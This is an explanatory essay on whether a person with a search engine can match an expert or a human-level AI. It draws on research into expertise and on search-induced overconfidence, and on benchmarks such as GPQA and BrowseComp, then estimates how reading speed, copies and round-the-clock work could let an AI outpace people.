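Making the computer a million times faster lets the obvious method handle five more cities, while switching to the better method lets the slow computer handle 22 more. On problems like this one, a machine that only thinks faster than we do has less of an advantage than the ratio of speeds suggests, and the same is true of a person who speeds up her brain.

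Speed still helps with many tasks, because the work they require grows only gradually with the size of the problem. Someone who reads a million times faster, for example, can read a million times as many papers. A machine can also be far better than people at a problem it can't solve perfectly. Most of the difficulty of the travelling salesman problem comes from requiring a perfect answer for every possible map. Ordinary programs find routes close to the shortest through thousands of cities, and specialists have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points in particular cases.

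### When the added hardware does the thinking

Adding speed and memory to a person is also harder than it sounds. Sotala points out in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that if you simulated a human brain on a computer, adding RAM wouldn't be enough to enlarge its working memory, the handful of things someone can keep in mind at once. People may differ in working memory because some are better at separating relevant from irrelevant information, which could depend on how their brain networks are organised. Enlarging working memory might therefore mean redesigning part of the mind. Deutsch can accept this, since he thinks software can change too, but nobody yet knows how to do that redesign.

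Speed has a different limit, which is set by whatever part of the thinking stays slow. Suppose an implant takes over nine tenths of a chemist's thinking and does it a million times faster, while the other tenth still goes through her neurons at the old pace. A job that took her ten hours now takes just over one, because the slow part still takes an hour, so she is only about ten times faster. To become a thousand times faster, she would have to move at least 99.9% of her thinking onto the implant.

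By then it is hard to say that the human is matching the machine. The original question was about a person with a search engine, and she is no longer that, though she may well be the same person, particularly if the additions came gradually and she remembers her earlier life. If her implant can run any program, it can also run the AI, and the comparison is then between the AI alone and the AI combined with a chemist. So equal range in Deutsch's sense supports neither the search claim nor the assistance claim, because consulting an AI is very different from having one as most of your brain.

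Sotala uses Bostrom's distinction between three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people, a collective one consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence is vastly smarter without needing to be faster. If Deutsch is right, a suitably extended person could understand any idea a machine could have. That would limit quality superintelligence, but machines could still outperform every existing person through speed or numbers.

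### The brain as evolution left it

The case against a nearby ceiling starts from the fact that brains exist. AI Impacts (2022) argues that all human brains taken together show that a physical system can do everything people do. One brain isn't enough to prove that a machine could, because no single person can do every job, and perhaps each brain has room for only one career.

Some things are physically possible but beyond anyone's power to make. For example, nobody could make the water in Niagara Falls repeat its exact movements of the last ten minutes. AI Impacts doesn't think building intelligence faces this obstacle, because an engineer doesn't have to copy a particular brain particle by particle, and existing AI already does many of the same kinds of things that brains do.

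There is also little reason to think the human level is special. AISafety.info points out that evolution can't plan ahead or scrap a design and start again, as an engineer can. It has to modify what already exists, and each version has to survive. The brain also has to run on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what a resting body uses, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Sotala adds that as the number of neurons increases, wiring takes up a growing share of the brain's volume, and that the channels neurons use to produce signals are unreliable. These constraints have nothing to do with how useful more intelligence would be, so it would be a coincidence if the benefits ran out at the human level.

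In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Rees suggests that living brains may already be close to their chemical and metabolic limits, and that no such limits apply to silicon. On this view, there may be a ceiling near the human level, but only for brains made of living tissue.

AI Impacts compares the speed of computer hardware with that of the brain. Neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, while a computer's clock can tick two billion times, about ten million times faster. Signals travel about a million times faster in a computer. The brain therefore has slow parts that a machine doesn't have to use. This doesn't mean a machine can think ten million times faster than a person, because a neuron can combine thousands of inputs before it fires and tens of billions of neurons work at once, whereas a processor may do only a few sums in one tick.

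Differences between people are another reason to doubt that we have reached a limit. Sotala cites the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented Americans identified between 1972 and 1997. Among people in the top 1% for ability, 32% of the top quarter earned a doctorate and 7.5% earned a patent, compared with 20% and 3.8% of the bottom quarter. In a more select group, roughly the top one in 10,000, 19% had patents.

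So more ability seems to keep helping even at the top of the human range. One weakness of the evidence is that teachers and universities may give the most promising students better opportunities. It also doesn't cover ability above the human range, where there is nobody to study.

### How much computation 20 watts allows

We can estimate how far the brain is from one physical limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, must release a minimum amount of heat. The minimum is k·T·ln 2, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, erasing one bit releases at least 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses 20 joules a second, so a device with the same power supply and temperature could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

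Estimates of what the brain actually does are much lower. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, and that more than 10²¹ was unlikely to be needed. The limit is about seven million times the lower figure.

That factor is rough, because an operation is not the same as an erasure. If each operation erased a thousand bits, the factor would fall to about seven thousand. But Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and a computer could in theory avoid most erasures by making its steps reversible. Either way, known physics seems to allow much more computation than the brain performs.

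Engineers are still far from using that room. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second and draws up to 700 watts. If Carlsmith's figure is right, the brain does comparable work with a thirty-fifth of the power. But machines aren't limited to the brain's 20 watts, and a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains.

Spare capacity of this kind doesn't by itself make a system more intelligent. An H100 can run much better language models today than anyone could have run on it in 2022, because programs and training have improved while the chip has stayed the same. Elephants don't understand subjects like chemistry, although their brains weigh more than three times as much as ours. The physical estimates remove one reason to expect a ceiling, but someone still has to find the programs that would make a machine smarter than us.

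### How expertise works and how far it could go

Sotala looks at human experts to try to work out what those programs would have to do. He wrote before today's language models existed, which dates his account of AI but not his account of expertise. He treats expertise as the ability to predict which actions will best serve a goal. On his reading of the research, it depends mainly on mental representations, the structures of knowledge that let an expert see at once what matters in a situation. Novices have to reason through their options, and often do badly because they don't know what is relevant.

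One of his examples is a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire in a one-storey house, with little effect. The room was too hot for a small kitchen fire, and too quiet for a fire that hot. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed moments later. The fire was in a basement he didn't know about. He first put his decision down to extrasensory perception, but he had noticed that the fire didn't fit the pattern of other kitchen fires.

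Experts simulate unfamiliar situations in their heads. The psychologist Gary Klein, whose work Sotala relies on, found that these simulations usually involve only about three causes and six steps, perhaps because working memory can't hold more. One professor used just inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market system. His one error was not foreseeing that the government would be more cautious about closing unproductive plants than it had promised.

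An AI with a larger working memory could include the government's caution and many other factors in its model. It could also keep the model explicit, compare it with events and correct it. Sotala thinks it could investigate several possibilities at once without losing track of the main question, and perhaps learn from less data than people need.

His evidence that this would help comes from the Good Judgment Project, a contest in predicting world events. The scoring system gives 0 for perfect predictions and 0.5 for random guessing. In the first year, the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. Superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were at 100 days. At least some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on their predictions, so they probably weren't considering vastly more factors than the others. Sotala infers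 that a modest increase in what forecasters can take into account might make them much more accurate. That seems a reasonable guess, but the contest only compared people with people, so it doesn't show how much improvement is possible beyond the best human forecasters.

Experts also need feedback. Sotala reports a list by the psychologist James Shanteau of professions in which experience does and doesn't produce skill. It does for weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants, but not for stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and soon finds out if she was right, while an intelligence analyst may face a unique case each time and never find out. An AI in the analyst's position would have the same difficulty, however large its working memory.

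But the boundary between these groups can move. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory. Sotala suggests that AI might find reliable patterns in other fields that now look unpredictable. Software could already use people's Facebook "likes" to judge their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends could.

### Diminishing returns, data and experiments

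Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that greater intelligence would keep producing greater results. Sotala summarises an argument by Anderson and Lawrence that the world is too complex to predict beyond a certain point, so each further gain takes exponentially more effort. Weather is the standard example. If small measurement errors doubled every two days, extending a ten-day forecast to 20 days would require measurements 32 times as accurate, and extending it to 30 days would require measurements about a thousand times as accurate.

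Sotala accepts that such limits exist, but replies that humans may be far from them. He expects sharply diminishing returns at some point and says nobody knows where. Even steeply diminishing returns can leave a lot of room for improvement. If every doubling of computing power brought the same small improvement, a million-fold increase would bring only 20 of them. But the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which is two doublings. Better organisation must account for much of the difference between the species, as must language and culture, so this comparison can't tell us how much a doubling is worth. It does make it hard to believe that cognitive gains always need enormous amounts of extra hardware.

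A stronger objection is that an AI would depend on data. Bill Hibbard, another sceptic whom Sotala discusses, argues that knowledge requires interaction with the world, which takes time. Sotala replies that people and machines can also get feedback from records. Chess players spend more time studying published games than playing, guessing the grandmaster's next move and then checking whether they were right. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, learned from human games and from playing against itself. An AI could test its predictions about social behaviour against the many conversations already online.

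This reply works better for games than for most other things. A program can simulate Go perfectly and so find out what would have happened after a different move, but a record of a conversation contains only what people said. Similarly, reading a thousand papers that use the old solvent in step six may not be enough to learn what the new one does. Sotala himself expects physics to need new experiments, but thinks an AI could master mathematics and software security largely without them.

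Where experiments are necessary, some limits apply to any researcher, human or AI. Halving the random error in an average takes four times as many measurements. Thinking faster also doesn't speed up a chemical reaction. Suppose a chemist's project lasts 100 days, of which she spends 40 thinking and 60 waiting for results. An AI that thought infinitely fast but ran the same experiments would still need 60 days. If it chose its experiments so well that it needed only half as many, it would need 30. Better judgment about what to try can therefore cut waiting time that faster thinking can't. Mathematical work that needs no experiments has no such waiting time, whether a human or a machine does it.

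## What a search engine adds to a person

Many questions don't need a new experiment because they already have published answers. For these questions, the claim that a search engine might let a layperson do as well as an expert or an AI looks most plausible, since anyone with a browser can reach the answers. Whether he can do as well depends largely on what he does before and after the engine returns its list of pages.

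### Six steps, most of them human

Suppose a man who last studied chemistry at school has to find out which mirror-image form of a drug a laboratory will mostly get if it uses a new solvent.

A person using a search engine first has to notice what he doesn't know. If he can't answer a question about a chemical reaction, he may not realize that the answer also depends on the catalyst, so he won't look that up. The engine responds to what he types, so it can do little about what he never thought of.

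Then he has to find the right search terms. Chemists call a reaction's preference for one mirror-image form "enantioselectivity". A search for that word and the name of the reaction will probably lead to research papers, while a search for "mirror image drug solvent" may lead to teaching pages. Modern engines match meanings as well as exact words, which helps, but they can't supply a condition he left out.

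The wording of a search can also bias its results. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) studied people whose search terms reflected what they already believed. Someone who expects coffee to be harmful might search for its risks, and the engine will return pages about risks. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, asking people to search again didn't help much because they used similar terms and got similarly one-sided results.

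The third step is picking among results, and the engine does most of this by reducing billions of pages to a short ranked list, which no person could do. The searcher still has to guess from titles and extracts which page to open, and the table he needs may be deep inside a thesis about a different drug. Human searchers gave up on most of the questions in BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts.

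Next he has to understand what he finds. Suppose the table gives the result as "80% ee". The "ee" stands for enantiomeric excess, the percentage of one form minus the percentage of the other, so the split is 90 to 10. He might think it means that 80% of the product is in one form. The engine will define the term if he asks, but he first has to suspect that he has misread it. Searching also doesn't seem to help people learn. Eliseev (2022), in *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, a dissertation with nine experiments, found no benefit to learning from searching, and some harm when the search distracted people from what they were supposed to learn.

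He also has to judge whether the result is reliable and whether it applies. The engine's ranking is a rough guide to quality, but it doesn't reflect how his laboratory's reaction differs from the published one. An expert might see at once that the difference in temperature doesn't matter and the difference in catalyst does.

Finally, he may have to combine sources. One paper might describe the new solvent with a different catalyst, and another might describe the right catalyst with other solvents. With an ordinary search engine, he has to make that inference himself. Search results can even narrow people's thinking. PsyPost's *Cognitive fixation from Google searches hurts a team's ability to innovate* describes an experiment in which 256 students had three minutes to list unusual uses for an umbrella or a shield, some with Google and some without. The teams with Google did worse because the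 results fixed people's minds on particular ideas.

Failures at these steps compound. Suppose he has noticed the gap in his knowledge, and each of the other five steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the rest. He would get through all five 33% of the time (0.8⁵), or 26% if he also had only an 80% chance of noticing the gap. A perfect engine that always led him to the right page would make one step certain, but would raise the 33% only to 41%. An expert who succeeded at each of the five steps 95% of the time would get through them all 77% of the time.

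These success rates are invented, and a real searcher can go back and try again. If he always recognised a failed step and could repeat it once, each step would succeed 96% of the time, and he would complete all five 82% of the time. That would be slightly better than an expert who went through the steps only once.

### Mistaking the web's knowledge for one's own

Psychologists have found that searching the web makes people overestimate what they know. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported nine experiments on this in *Searching for Explanations* (2015). In the basic design, some participants searched the web for explanations of everyday things, while others answered without searching. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without outside help. Those who had searched rated themselves higher.

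This happened even when their searches had failed to find an answer, according to Medical Xpress' *Searching the Internet inflates estimates of internal knowledge* (2015). The effect shrank or vanished when the experimenters gave people the link to a page instead of having them search for it, or when the later ratings were about people's own lives, about which the web has little information.

*People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) used questions with short factual answers. In one experiment, people answered ten general-knowledge questions, either alone or with Google, and then predicted their score on a second test without Google. Those who had used Google predicted higher scores but didn't do better, according to *We mistake information we've googled for our own knowledge* (Reynolds, 2021).

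Google's speed seems to be part of the cause. Texas McCombs' *We’re Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*, an account from Ward's own university, describes a version in which Google's results arrived 25 seconds late. People who used the delayed version were no more confident than people who had answered without Google. In the last experiment, people answered 50 questions with either Google or Wikipedia. Later they saw those questions again, mixed with 20 new ones, and had to say where each answer had come from. The Google users were more likely than the Wikipedia users to say that an answer they had looked up came from their own memory.

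One could argue that the people Ward tested weren't entirely mistaken. *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, a review of the philosophical debate, discusses Otto, a character in a thought experiment who has a poor memory and writes everything down in a notebook. If the notebook's contents count as things Otto believes, perhaps the web's contents could count as things we know. But Ward asked people to predict their scores on a test they would take without the web, when they couldn't look anything up.

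Other researchers have tried to replicate the main finding, with mixed results. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) reports four experiments that replicated it. People who searched for explanations gave higher ratings to their own ability to explain than people who read the same explanations without searching did.

Flanagin and Lew (2023), in *Individual Inferences in Web-Based Information Environments*, asked 178 people 15 trivia questions. Those who searched immediately expected to get 73% on a similar quiz without a search engine, compared with 62% for those who had to commit to an answer before searching. In a second experiment, everyone answered first. Searching afterwards still raised people's ratings of their own memory (3.70 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.36 in a group that saw no answers), but it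 did not significantly change the scores they expected.

Mattes and Pieschl (2022), in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*, also scored what people wrote. Their 166 participants had 15 minutes per question to explain things such as why cloudy nights are warmer, sometimes with the web and sometimes without. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and two raters scored each answer out of 7. Before writing, participants overestimated their performance by an average of 0.60 points with the web and 0.25 points without it. The difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation and was significant only on a one-sided test.

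The bias largely went away when Mattes and Pieschl told people how the raters would score the answers. So some of the apparent overconfidence may come from people setting a lower standard for a good explanation than the raters did. Fisher and his colleagues had reported that using the web also inflated people's confidence about unrelated questions afterwards, but the earlier experiment that Mattes and Pieschl were replicating found the effect only for the questions people had searched for.

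A related finding from 2011 has held up less well. Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported that hard questions make people think of computers, which slows them in naming the colour in which a word like "Google" appears. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, which failed in 2018. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* (2020) reports another attempt, which did not clearly find the effect either. Neither attempt tested whether searching makes people overrate their knowledge, but both are a reason to be careful with striking results in this field.

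The inflation in confidence is probably real but small, and it depends on how easy the search feels. It matters for the search claim because the layperson's best hope was to notice his mistakes and try again. Mattes and Pieschl suggest that overconfident people may stop too early and accept inadequate answers. That seems likely, but these experiments mostly measured confidence and didn't count how many good answers people missed by stopping.

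### Search engines on an IQ test

Having access to an answer is different from being able to work one out. *The Internet as Cognitive Enhancement* notes that people often equate information with knowledge. One way to separate access from intelligence is to test a search engine without a person to do the other steps.

Liu and Shi (2015) tested 50 search engines, along with people aged 6, 12 and 18, in *Quantitative Analysis of Whether Machine Intelligence Can Surpass Human Intelligence*. They typed or read out each question, and an engine scored only if its first result contained the right answer within three minutes. Some questions asked for facts, such as the longest river in the world. Others needed a little reasoning, such as which of snake, tree, tiger, dog and rabbit is the odd one out, or what the weather is like if the ground is wet and most people in the street have umbrellas.

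Google scored highest of the engines, with 26.5 points out of 100, while the six-year-olds scored 55.5. The totals don't show how different the two profiles are, so the table gives the sum of the weighted marks in each of the test's four parts.

| Part of the test (maximum marks) | Google | Age 6 | Age 12 | Age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking in questions (10) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| General knowledge, translation and arithmetic (15) | 13.5 | 3 | 6.75 | 12 |
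| Reasoning and invention (65) | 0 | 32.5 | 57.75 | 65 |
| Giving answers in text, sound and pictures (10) | 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total (100) | 26.5 | 55.5 | 84.5 | 97 |

Google scored higher than the 18-year-olds on knowledge but scored zero on reasoning. If a six-year-old could use Google perfectly on the knowledge questions, we estimate that her knowledge score would rise from 3 to 13.5 and her total from 55.5 to 66, which is still well below the total for a 12-year-old with no search engine.

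The exact scores aren't very reliable. Twenty experts chose the weights, and if knowledge had counted for half of the marks instead of 15%, Google would have beaten the six-year-olds. It is also unclear how many people took the test. *Quantitative Analysis* reports 150, but Liu and Shi's *A Study on Artificial Intelligence IQ and Standard Intelligent Model* (2015) gives the same human scores and mentions three human subjects. Every human mark on the subtests is a multiple of 25, which would be unlikely if each were an average over 50 people.

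The reasoning scores are more informative, because all 50 engines got zero. A search engine with an AI-written answer at the top of the page would do far better today, but because a language model would be doing the reasoning. The engines of 2014 are, by definition, closer to what a human with search has.

### GPQA and the specialists who could search

*GPQA* (2023), by David Rein and colleagues, is the most direct experiment on the search claim. The initials stand for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A." Rein and colleagues wanted questions that experts could answer but skilled outsiders could not, even with full access to the web.

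To build the GPQA benchmark, researchers hired 61 people who had a PhD or were working towards one to write difficult four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A second expert in the same field answered each question and suggested improvements. The writer could then revise it before a third expert and three non-experts tried it. Writers earned bonuses when the experts got their question right and the non-experts got it wrong.

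The non-experts were specialists from the other fields in the project, so a physicist might get a question on genetics. They could use any website but no AI assistant, had to spend at least 15 minutes on each question, and earned a bonus for each correct answer. They spent an average of 37 minutes per question.

The non-experts got 34% right, when guessing would have given 25%. The experts got 65%, or 74% excluding clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. The table gives the scores for all 546 questions. The last column gives an estimate of how often the non-experts knew the answer, assuming they guessed at random whenever they didn't. For a score s, that share is (s − 25%) / 75%.

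| Subject | Questions | Experts | Non-experts with the web | Non-experts, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 105 | 67% | 43% | 24% |
| Physics | 227 | 57% | 33% | 10% |
| Chemistry | 214 | 72% | 31% | 9% |
| All | 546 | 65% | 34% | 12% |

After half an hour or more with web access, clever people with advanced training in another science worked out about one answer in eight. With the same correction, the experts knew just over half.

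A sample chemistry question shows why searching helped so little. It describes two consecutive reactions and asks how many different molecules the final mixture contains. You can look up every term in it, and probably both types of reaction, but no page is likely to give the number. You have to follow the atoms through both reactions and see which of the resulting structures are the same. In terms of the six steps, the non-experts could find plenty of relevant pages but had trouble understanding and combining them.

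The experiment had no group of non-experts who answered without the web, so we don't know how much of the 34% scored by those who did use it came from searching. The question writers were also paid more when searching failed, so the gap between experts and non-experts is probably wider than it would be on questions typical of an expert's work. On the other hand, the non-experts were experienced researchers, and a layperson would presumably have done worse.

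### Language models on the same questions

When Rein and colleagues tested GPT-4, it scored 39%, slightly more than the non-experts. Giving it a search tool hardly changed the result. Developers now usually report results on a subset of 198 questions called Diamond, and OpenAI reports 96% for GPT-6 Astra.

The human scores on Diamond, about 81% for experts and 22% for non-experts, make a poor comparison because of how Rein and colleagues chose the subset. They kept questions that the experts had got right and most of the non-experts had got wrong, which raised the experts' score and lowered the non-experts' score to below chance. OpenAI later gave the Diamond questions to a new group of experts with PhDs, who scored about 70%, a fairer estimate of expert performance.

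Search can't explain much of the models' lead over people. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that reasons for longer, scored 88.4% without any tools. Specialists from other fields scored far lower even with a search engine. Even if GPT-6 Astra could search, most of the improvement since GPT-4 must have come from changes in the models themselves.

The multiple-choice format raises everyone's scores, since recognising an answer is easier than producing one, but the people had the same four options. Leaks are a more serious concern. The questions have been on the internet since 2023, and although Rein and colleagues included a marker string so that developers could filter them out of training data, nobody outside a company can check that it did. If more than about 4% of Diamond's official answers are wrong, a score of 96% would mean that the model had reproduced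 some of the errors, which would suggest it had seen the answers. Leaks could account for some of the last few points, but they are less likely to explain the whole rise from 39%, because models have also become much better at new problems.

The search claim is therefore false for questions like these, at least when people have about half an hour for each one. It holds up much better for trivia. Ward's participants got more answers right with Google than without it, and a layperson with a browser might well beat an expert without one. Search closes the gap when the answer is on a page that the layperson can find and will recognise, but the expert keeps most of her lead when the answer has to be worked out from several pages, and she can use the search engine too. Nobody has measured how much professional work is of each kind.

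## What a human-level AI with full search access could do

An AI that searches alone has to do all six steps of a search itself, from noticing what it doesn't know to combining the pages it finds. Suppose it has an ordinary search engine with access to the whole web, and does each step only as well as a competent person. It draws only inferences that a person with the same information could have drawn, and makes mistakes about as often. To see whether it could still outperform a person with the same search engine, we can start by assuming no other differences between them, then add the likely ones one at a time.

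### A person at a terminal

At the start, the AI reads at human speed, forgets as much as people do, has studied one subject, stops work in the evening and exists in a single copy. With these limits, it amounts to a person with a search engine.

A human-level AI with full search access might have to type a query, wait for the results and read them, as we do. Language models with search tools work roughly like this. They don't absorb the engine's index of billions of pages, and the engine doesn't return better results to a machine than to a person. People who expect more than this often assume that a program can draw directly on everything else a computer can reach. Running on a computer doesn't guarantee that ability. A word processor, for example, can't play the video games installed on the same machine.

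But some connections to a tool are more direct than others. Someone who mails sums to an accountant and waits a month for the answers gets the same numbers as someone with a pocket calculator, but will do far fewer sums in a year. The deflationary answer is right about where a human-level AI would start and what a single search would return, and is wrong only if it assumes that the AI would have to stay at that starting point. Existing systems already differ from a person at a terminal in several ways, and some of the differences are disadvantages.

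### Reading speed and memory

An adult typically reads English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, which comes to about 114,000 words, or one long novel, in eight hours without a break. If an AI reads 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models work with) a second, and each token averages three quarters of a word, it would cover 13.5 million words in an hour. The person would need 118 eight-hour days to read that much. Real AI speeds vary a lot with the model and the hardware, but even at a tenth of this speed, the AI would read in an hour what takes the person nearly 12 of those days.

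To answer the solvent question in an afternoon, a chemist has to guess from titles which few papers to open. The AI can open every paper that cites the original synthesis, so it hardly needs to choose among results. Search access doesn't improve its understanding of each paper, so it will probably overlook any flaw in an experiment that a competent chemist would overlook, however many other papers it has read.

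Thinking speeds up less than reading does. A language model can process a long input largely in parallel, but it has to produce its output, including its step-by-step reasoning, one token at a time. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) estimates that a model can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take him a week, although he thinks its judgment is generally worse than ours. If his week has 40 hours, the model is 80 times faster. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so his estimate may be generous.

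Fast reading is of little use to a system that can't keep what it reads. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. At 5,000 tokens a second, the AI would fill a million-token window in 200 seconds, and would then have to remove or condense earlier text to read more. Many agents summarise their earlier work to make room. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, acknowledges that each summary can lose details, such as why an attempted repair failed, and describes a newer method that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier text.

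A model can recall text within its context window very well. In one test, the model has to find a particular passage among eight similar ones in a text of half a million to a million tokens. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%. A person would need six or seven days just to read a million tokens, and probably couldn't say afterwards which of eight similar passages came fifth.

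Better retention saves rereading and lets the AI use a detail from the first paper when it gets to the thousandth. But it can remember two facts without noticing that they belong together. A thousand papers make 499,500 pairs. If the AI spent a minute deciding whether each pair was relevant to the solvent, it would need 347 days without a break. People avoid this by judging which pairs are worth thinking about, and we have assumed that the AI's judgment is no better than theirs.

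### Knowing every field

Most people learn one profession, but language models learn from text about almost everything, so the next step is to assume the AI knows each field about as well as a competent practitioner. This doesn't improve its reasoning within any field, but it now always has the training the problem calls for. In the earlier search example, the AI would have the expert's 77% chance of success instead of the layperson's 33%, and it would do as well in tax law and Amharic grammar as in chemistry.

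The non-experts on GPQA lacked breadth because they were able scientists answering questions outside their fields. A group of people can have the same breadth as the AI, so a fair comparison might be with a chemist who can call colleagues. She would still have to realise that her problem had a pharmacological side before she knew to call a pharmacologist, whereas the AI could notice this by itself.

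An AI with an ordinary specialist's knowledge of every field would still fail on a question that only the three best specialists in the world could answer. Its breadth also wouldn't give it knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how a particular reaction smells when it is about to go wrong.

### Hours, copies and shared notes

An AI that never stops can work 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many as a person who works 40, before counting any difference in speed. AISafety.info adds that it need not lose motivation, which could matter a great deal in a long, boring search. But longer hours don't improve the plan, and an agent that misunderstands its instructions can do eight hours of useless work overnight.

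A trained model can be copied, and each copy needs only more hardware to run on, whereas each additional human chemist takes more than twenty years to raise and train. A hundred copies can read different papers or all attempt the same problem. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 20 copies have an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. The real chance is lower because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and someone still has to recognise which attempt succeeded. Copies also can't speed up work in which every step needs the result of the one before.

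The advantage of sharing results depends on how fast the copies read. If a hundred people working on a problem each wrote a 1,000-word note every day, reading everyone else's notes would take each person almost seven hours, leaving about an hour of the workday for the problem itself. This is one reason why large organisations have departments and managers, and why one department may never hear what another has found out. At 3,750 words a second, an AI could read the other 99 notes in 26 seconds, so each copy could avoid dead ends that the others had already found.

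AISafety.info expects an advanced AI to become like a hive of thousands or millions of geniuses that coordinate perfectly and share information instantly. Copies of today's models fall well short of that because their weights stay fixed while they work. A copy that has worked out a difficult technique can only describe it to the others in text, which they may misunderstand. Unlike a human teacher with a class, developers could later give the technique to every new copy by training it into the weights.

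### A 100-day project

The combined effect of these differences can be roughly calculated. Suppose a project takes a person 100 eight-hour working days, with 50 spent reading, 30 thinking and 20 waiting for experiments or other people, and no overlap between them. Assume the AI reads 100 times faster and thinks 10 times faster. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above.

| Change | Reading | Thinking | Waiting | Total days |
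|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a search engine | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Reads 100 times faster | 0.5 | 30 | 20 | 50.5 |
| Thinks 10 times faster | 0.5 | 3 | 20 | 23.5 |
| Works 24 hours a day | 0.2 | 1 | 20 | 21.2 |
| Reads and thinks instantly | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

An AI that reads 100 times faster and thinks 10 times faster than the person finishes the project in 23.5 days, about a quarter of the time the person takes. Even a faster AI could not finish in under 20 days, because that much of the project is waiting. A project with no waiting, such as a proof based entirely on published results, would take 3.5 days instead of 80, less than a twentieth of the time.

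Copies of the AI might shorten the wait in some cases. If the 20 days consist of four separate five-day experiments, and the laboratory has enough equipment to run them all at once, the wait falls to five days and the whole project to 8.5 days. A department of human chemists could do the same. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, adding copies or chemists won't shorten the wait.

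The AI can also work on other projects while it waits. Each project lasts 23.5 days but takes 3.5 days of the AI's own work, so a single copy could keep six or seven going at once. An employer who pays for finished projects might therefore see a much larger difference than a patient waiting for one particular drug.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's speed, collective and quality forms of superintelligence help to describe our AI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he illustrated the speed form with a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, which he suggested could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Our AI thinks only 10 times faster than a person, so it is at best a weak example of this form, although its reading speed comes closer.

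A group counts as a collective superintelligence only if it vastly outperforms any existing system, including companies and the scientific community, across many general fields. A hundred copies of a competent worker would not be enough, but a million copies that shared notes well might be, at least for work that divides into parts.

Our AI can't be a quality superintelligence, because we assumed its individual steps are no better than a person's. Extra time doesn't fully make up for this. A club chess player with ten hours for each game instead of one would play better, but would probably still lose to the world champion.

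The distinction may be hard to see from outside. Suppose a thousand copies work for a month and produce a new proof with 10,000 simple steps. A competent person could have taken each step, but the result looks like the work of a much better mathematician. Bostrom also thought that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two. A fast enough AI could use its extra time to design one whose individual steps are better.

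A human-level AI with full search access would be much more than a person with a search engine, but not necessarily a superintelligence. It seems likely to exceed the best humans at tasks that require covering a lot of material, but not at tasks that require rare insight.

### BrowseComp

OpenAI has given people and agents nearly the same search task. Its benchmark BrowseComp, published in 2025, has 1,266 questions on subjects including history, science and entertainment. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains that the questions are hard to answer but have short answers that are easy to check. One of OpenAI's examples asks for a paper from a certain conference, given only the years it might have appeared and where its first and fourth authors had studied. Two short biographies are enough to confirm the answer, but finding it by brute force might mean going through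 thousands of papers. At two minutes each, 5,000 papers would take about 167 hours.

OpenAI's human searchers could use the web but no AI assistant, and could give up after two hours. They solved about 29% of the problems. Early models did worse. Web access barely helped GPT-4o, which scored 0.6% without it and 1.9% with it, while o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason for longer, scored 9.9% without it. Deep Research, an agent that OpenAI had trained partly on this kind of task, scored about 10% with little computing power and 51.5% with a lot.

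By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting BrowseComp scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most such scores come from the developers, but OpenRouter, a company that sells access to models, tested Opus 5 itself in August and got 89.0% with its best search setup. Newer models have come out since, but the launch benchmarks for GPT-6.2 Astra in thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* don't include BrowseComp.

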